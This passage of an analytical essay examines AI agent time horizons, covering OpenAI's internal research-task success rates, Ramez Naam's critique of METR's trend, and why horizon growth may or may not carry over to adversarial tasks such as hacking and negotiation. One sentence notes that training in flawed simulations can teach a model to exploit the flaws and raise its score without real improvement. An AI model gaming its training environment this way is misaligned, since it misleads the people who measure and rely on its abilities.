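In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report counts tasks that agents complete on their own, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so joining their results into one series would be a mistake.

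Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

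With differences this large, a change in which tasks people delegate can look like a change in the agents' ability. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for running models (25% success). If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

The mix of tasks done by OpenAI's agents changed between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. Agents are good at both. The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a 72% success rate at answering technical questions. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan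 casi la* (2026).

The change in the mix of tasks could also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI says staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting the tasks by length controls for the increase in length, but two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. If people gave agents harder four-hour tasks in October than in March, the rise from 13% to 35% understates the progress.

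Researchers' accounts suggest that judgment remains the weaker part of the models' research work. For GPT-6 Astra, they said that people came up with all the central ideas and models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on its initial training described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections about a few ideas, but there is little other evidence about choices whose results took a long time to arrive.

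### Naam's case for slower growth

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data contradict the forecasts built on METR's trend. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap with METR's trend is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than that trend from June to October.

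Naam compares the horizon he calculated with a projected one. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability, so a newer model's score gives an estimate of its horizon even where METR hasn't measured it. For OpenAI, the projected horizon is about nine hours, 33 times the one Naam calculated.

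METR's November update makes the projection look reasonable. If the working week Faisal reports is a 50% horizon, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours. So Naam is right about the large gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's internal record, but the claim about growth is harder to support.

Four months is a short time to measure growth. At METR's pace, horizons would have doubled about once between June and October. On tasks where agents succeeded 80% of the time in June, one doubling would raise success to about 88%. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on detecting whether success rose by about eight percentage points while the tasks were also changing.

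OpenAI's figures for March and October give a rough check over a longer period. The midpoints of its two length groups, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which is one doubling apart. The difference in log odds between the groups is therefore the slope β, and METR's formula then gives both horizons:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
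| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages imply fairly fast growth in the 50% horizon and very slow growth in the 80% horizon, because the curve's slope became flatter. Success rose at both task lengths, but the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, so the curve predicts little improvement on very short ones. On METR's software tasks, however, the slope stayed roughly constant and the two horizons grew together.

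The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's, although his includes adjustments missing from this calculation. The match is only weak evidence for his argument, because both 80% horizons are far below the two-hour mark where these data begin, and a small change in the data moves them a lot. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every 4.5 months instead of every 19, and the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, the same as METR's reported pace.

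OpenAI's record is thus good evidence that time horizons are shorter on this kind of work, but not that they are growing more slowly. A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of a working week, or about four doublings shorter. The 50% horizon could be growing as fast as on METR's tasks or somewhat slower, and the growth rate of the 80% horizon could be almost anything.

### Why an internal horizon is shorter

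One reply to Naam is that internal and benchmark horizons measure different things, so a gap between them doesn't make either one wrong. METR (2026) gives another example of such a gap in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Newcomers to a project can take around ten times as long as its experts, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Stricter standards could account for the rest, since having maintainers instead of automated tests judge Sonnet 4.5's work shortened its horizon about sixfold.

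Impossible requests also shorten an internal horizon, and they shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests are too vague to fulfil or depend on a broken tool. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to complete 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon becomes about five times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases, so his figure of 16 minutes depends on how common they are.

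METR and OpenAI's staff also choose tasks differently. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, whereas OpenAI's staff delegate work because they need it done, whether or not models are about to get good at it.

This reply works better for the level of time horizons than for their growth rate, because a constant difference in context, standards or impossible requests would leave the doubling time unchanged. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, the tasks that people delegate may be changing, or ability on benchmarks may be growing faster than ability at real work. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving each new model the same set of old research requests.

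### From research judgment to strategy

Someone who runs a research project, like the head of a company, has to choose between options before the results are in and notice when to give up on a plan. If models struggle with these decisions in research, where no one opposes them, slow and unclear feedback probably causes some of their poor results in business simulations. Those results would then be weaker evidence that models struggle because of opponents.

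However, the size of the research gap isn't a direct estimate of the gap on adversarial strategic tasks. Researchers can usually repeat an experiment, which is how METR discovered that the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. A negotiator can't rerun a meeting to see whether a different offer would have worked, and the other side has learned from the first one. People at OpenAI also check the agents' work before relying on it, whereas an opponent who finds a mistake has a reason to exploit it.

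Contests are easier in one respect, because only relative ability matters. An AI-designed evaluation that falls short of METR's standard is useless even if the alternatives are worse, whereas a company with mediocre judgment can still do well if its competitors have worse judgment. Models might therefore start winning some strategic contests while their research judgment is still below that of experts, and how soon would depend on their opponents.

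## Why growth might or might not carry over

Time horizons have grown at roughly similar rates on software tasks and on hacking tasks without an active defender, and models have become much better at chess. Nobody has measured a growth rate against an active defender, a skilled negotiator or a rival company. A forecast for those tasks therefore depends on why horizons grow. The main possible explanations are a general ability that all tasks draw on, the feedback available in training, how mistakes build up over a long task, and the unit of measurement.

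If AI performance is worse on strategic tasks by the same amount at every task length, time horizons on those tasks lag behind the software ones but double just as fast. They double more slowly if the penalty rises with task length. Software and strategic tasks could therefore have different doubling times even if they depend on exactly the same ability.

### One ability behind many tasks

The main reason to expect growth to carry over is that models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, both started growing about twice as fast in early 2024. If only programming had improved, the index should have sped up less.

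Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a single number summarizes a model's performance well within METR's suite. They estimated one ability score for each model from its results on all 228 tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence of a common ability across software tasks, but it can't show that negotiation depends on the same ability.

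Robotics is a better test of generality because it is so different from programming. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained control programs on many robotics benchmarks without any tuning for those tasks. The evaluations differ in how much task knowledge and how many actions they allow, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, a general model apparently did well in a domain that used to require specialised training.

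Witkin explains the parallel rise in benchmark scores differently. In a comment at Transformer, he argues that the benchmarks in METR's cross-domain comparison share many sources of error and that the leading AI companies are aggressively training for all of these benchmarks. Scores could then rise together without any general ability, and performance would lag on tasks that nobody trains for.

Strategic games could help to settle this, but METR's comparison included none. The Game Arena ratings are less encouraging than the benchmark results. Twelve of the models listed earlier have ratings for both chess and poker, and the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.17, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Luck in poker weakens any correlation, and twelve models are too few for a precise figure. OpenAI's models improved at both games. But if model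 rankings differ this much between two games with fixed rules, a broad index is a poor guide to how a model will do in any particular contest.

Hacking undefended targets fits the general-ability explanation best, since it uses many of the same skills as programming and AI time horizons on it have grown at a similar rate. Network defence fits the explanation badly, because the small model alias2-mini defended well but attacked badly.

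### What reinforcement learning can practise

AI companies improve some skills more than others, because reinforcement learning works only where they can tell good attempts from bad ones. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule of thumb, the verifier's rule, which says that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checking one is fast, easy to repeat and not distorted by luck.

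By that standard, an opponent is not an obstacle. A chess game has a clear result that a computer can check instantly, and a model can play against copies of itself, so it always has opponents of its own strength. Go programs such as KataGo became superhuman by training this way. But practice against copies gives little protection against opponents who play differently, as the attacks on KataGo showed. The problem could be worse in negotiation, because two copies of a model may develop habits that no human counterpart shares.

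Delayed feedback is much harder to get around. A model that plays ten-minute games one after another can finish about 52,000 in a year and learn from each before starting the next, while a year-long contest gives it only one result. Running a thousand such contests at once gives a thousand results, but they all arrive at the end of the year, so the model can't apply what it learns until the second year. A single win or loss also gives little guidance about which of several hundred decisions mattered.

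Simulation can replace some of this waiting. If a simulated year takes a day to run, a model can go through 365 rounds of learning in a real year. How much it learns about the real contest depends on what the designers have to guess:

- A Go program needs no guesses, because the rules of Go are the whole environment.
- A cyber range can run real software, but its designers have to choose how a defender behaves.
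- A simulated company needs invented customers and competitors as well, such as CEO-Bench's rule-bound competitor or Vending-Bench's gullible suppliers.

More training in a flawed simulation can teach a model to exploit the flaws. Its score would then rise without any improvement in real contests. One check would be to train a model in one business simulation and test it in another, built by different designers and with rivals that behave differently.

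Early signals can also replace a slow final result. A company can reward higher sales or fewer cancellations without waiting a year for profits. But these signals can point the wrong way, as the first month's cash balance would have done in Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run.

Growth might be slower on tasks where reinforcement learning can't help. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning shortened the doubling time from seven months to about three and a half. If hard-to-verify tasks missed that benefit entirely and stayed at seven months, their horizons would grow 11-fold over two years, compared with 116-fold on software. The essay predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shows no sign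 of a slowdown yet, so any such gap would still be widening.

However, the available comparison suggests a much smaller difference. When Whitfill and colleagues had maintainers, rather than automated tests, judge the same code, growth slowed only modestly, if at all. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but that finding is about how capable the models are now, not how fast they are improving. Some skills that models learn on verifiable tasks, such as checking their own work, probably help on other tasks too. So the verifier's rule is a good reason to expect slower growth in year-long business and political contests, but a weak reason to expect it in short contests with a clear winner.

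### When mistakes accumulate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a very simple account of why models fail at long tasks. In each minute of human working time, a model has the same chance of making an error that ruins the attempt. Its success rate is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the model's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

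Setting P = 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Recovering the original length takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at one doubling every four months. In this model, halving the error rate doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, which explains why they grow together.

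Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took the good fit as a hint that AI agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. An opponent makes recovery even harder. Whether this slows growth depends on how models are improving.

Imagine a model that makes one error an hour on average and repairs 90% of them. Fatal errors then occur at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and the 50% horizon is ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 hours. Now add an opponent who turns half of the otherwise repairable errors into defeat. The fatal rate rises to 0.55 an hour and the horizon falls to 1.3 hours. The table compares two ways the model might improve:

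| | Horizon without an opponent | Horizon with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Makes a quarter as many errors | 27.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Repairs 97.5% of errors instead of 90% | 27.7 hours | 1.4 hours |

The two improvements look identical on software, where each doubles the time horizon twice. Against the opponent, making fewer errors still doubles it twice, but better repair adds almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models had become much better at abandoning actions that didn't work, so at least some of the growth on software comes from better repair, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

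An opponent who learns during the contest would slow the growth of time horizons even if models improved only by making fewer errors. If the opponent's learning makes the chance of a fatal error rise in proportion to the time already spent, the exponent in Ord's formula becomes −(t/h)². Halving the error rate then lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

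Researchers have disputed this year whether failure rates rise or fall during a task, but only for tasks without opponents. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change during the task. Every model appeared to have a falling rate. The shape parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, where 1 means a constant rate and lower values mean a faster decline. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes from these results that his constant rate was probably wrong. If the estimates are right, a person would do better on much longer tasks than a model with the same 50% horizon.

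When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, the average failure rate can fall over time even if the rate on each task stays constant. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. After eight hours, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average failure rate is about an eighth of what it was at the start.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's success curves can't distinguish between these possibilities, and tries to distinguish between them using repeated attempts at the same task. Two attempts at the same task face the same difficulty, but chance affects each one separately. On Zhao's assumptions, if the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that both attempts succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. If the rate rises during the task, both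 attempts succeed more often than that.

None of Zhao's main estimates clearly shows a falling rate. In METR's original data, attempts launched at different times suggest a rising rate for the five leading models. In the revised data, the same test suggests a rising rate for three of the five leading models with enough data, but for none of the ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound during a task, or that long tasks are harder for models than their human times suggest.

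*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) provides some more direct evidence that mistakes compound. In its experiments, earlier errors made later ones more likely, but only in models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 model's accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. Reasoning may therefore have removed much of this problem for tasks without an opponent.

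Curve fitting alone won't answer the question. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, Ord's curve and METR's ranked models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. METR also warns that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on tasks that a model usually fails can even lower its 80% horizon.

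A bigger problem for Ord's model is that opponents make mistakes too. A chess player who blunders still wins if the other side blunders worse, and in poker a longer match favours the stronger player. Accumulating error is a better explanation where one side has to avoid a single irreversible loss, as when an intruder can be locked out or a company can go bankrupt. Even there, a mistake doesn't always lead to that loss. On the enterprise network, the attacker that defenders detected fastest went on to take the most machines.

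### When doublings aren't equal

All of these explanations treat a doubling of the time horizon as a fixed amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the difficulty of METR's tasks increase in any way with the time humans take to complete them, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

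Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where a flat region should matter most.

A flat region, where difficulty rises slowly with task length, can make two domains seem to grow at different rates even when they depend on the same underlying ability. Suppose that ability rises by one unit every four months, and that each doubling of task length adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty between 2 and 32 minutes and a whole unit beyond that. A domain with a two-minute horizon would reach 32 minutes in four months. A domain that started at 32 minutes would need 16 months for the same four doublings, which would take it to about eight and a half hours. Over the first four months, the doubling time would be one month in the first domain and four months in the second.

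This is a reason to distrust comparisons over short periods between software and domains with much shorter horizons, such as computer use in 2025 or hacking in Peters's data. It doesn't explain a difference that lasts for years, because the flat region is narrow and the best software horizons passed it long ago. The flat region is also a property of METR's software tasks, and other domains may have flat regions elsewhere or none. Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason for tasks longer than those in the current suite to follow the same line.

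Errors in the human times are a smaller worry for growth rates. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Neither changed the doubling time much. One untested problem that could change it is that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. They would finish faster, so the longest tasks would look too short and METR's trend too slow. Contests have a similar problem, since the people who can beat a strong opponent are usually experts.

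Doubling times are much less robust to a change in how horizons are defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. On that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People and models both fail more often on longer tasks, so both success curves slope downwards, and a small rise in the model's curve can move the horizon, where the two curves cross, a long way.

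Forecasts also depend on the choice of trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress that matched METR's data equally well and gave similar results for the past but very different forecasts. Corrections to the method have had smaller effects. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a statistical mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

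Gregory Lewis, whose August 2026 critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that capability has no good scale. A bridge that holds twice the load is twice as strong, but negotiating skill has no comparable unit. Test scores, Elo points and time horizons can rank models, but they differ on how much better one model is than another. The steady doubling of software horizons is exponential growth when measured in hours but linear growth when measured in doublings.

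Lewis's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether models are improving, in some absolute sense, as fast at strategy as at programming. It matters less for practical forecasts. For example, the date when a model will be able to break into a company's network half the time doesn't depend on how anyone measures capability.

Comparing the dates when two domains reached the same horizon also avoids the problem of unequal doublings. Software horizons reached about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the Lyptus trend puts hacking horizons at the same length in June, four months later. Software passed three hours by August 2025, and hacking did so about six months later, in February 2026. These lags don't depend on whether progress is measured in hours, doublings or any other unit that keeps tasks in the same order of length. The lag would keep growing if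 hacking were falling steadily behind, but the change from four months to six is well within the error of these estimates. The same comparison for contests with an opponent would need only the dates when models first matched people who had an hour, a day and a week to prepare.
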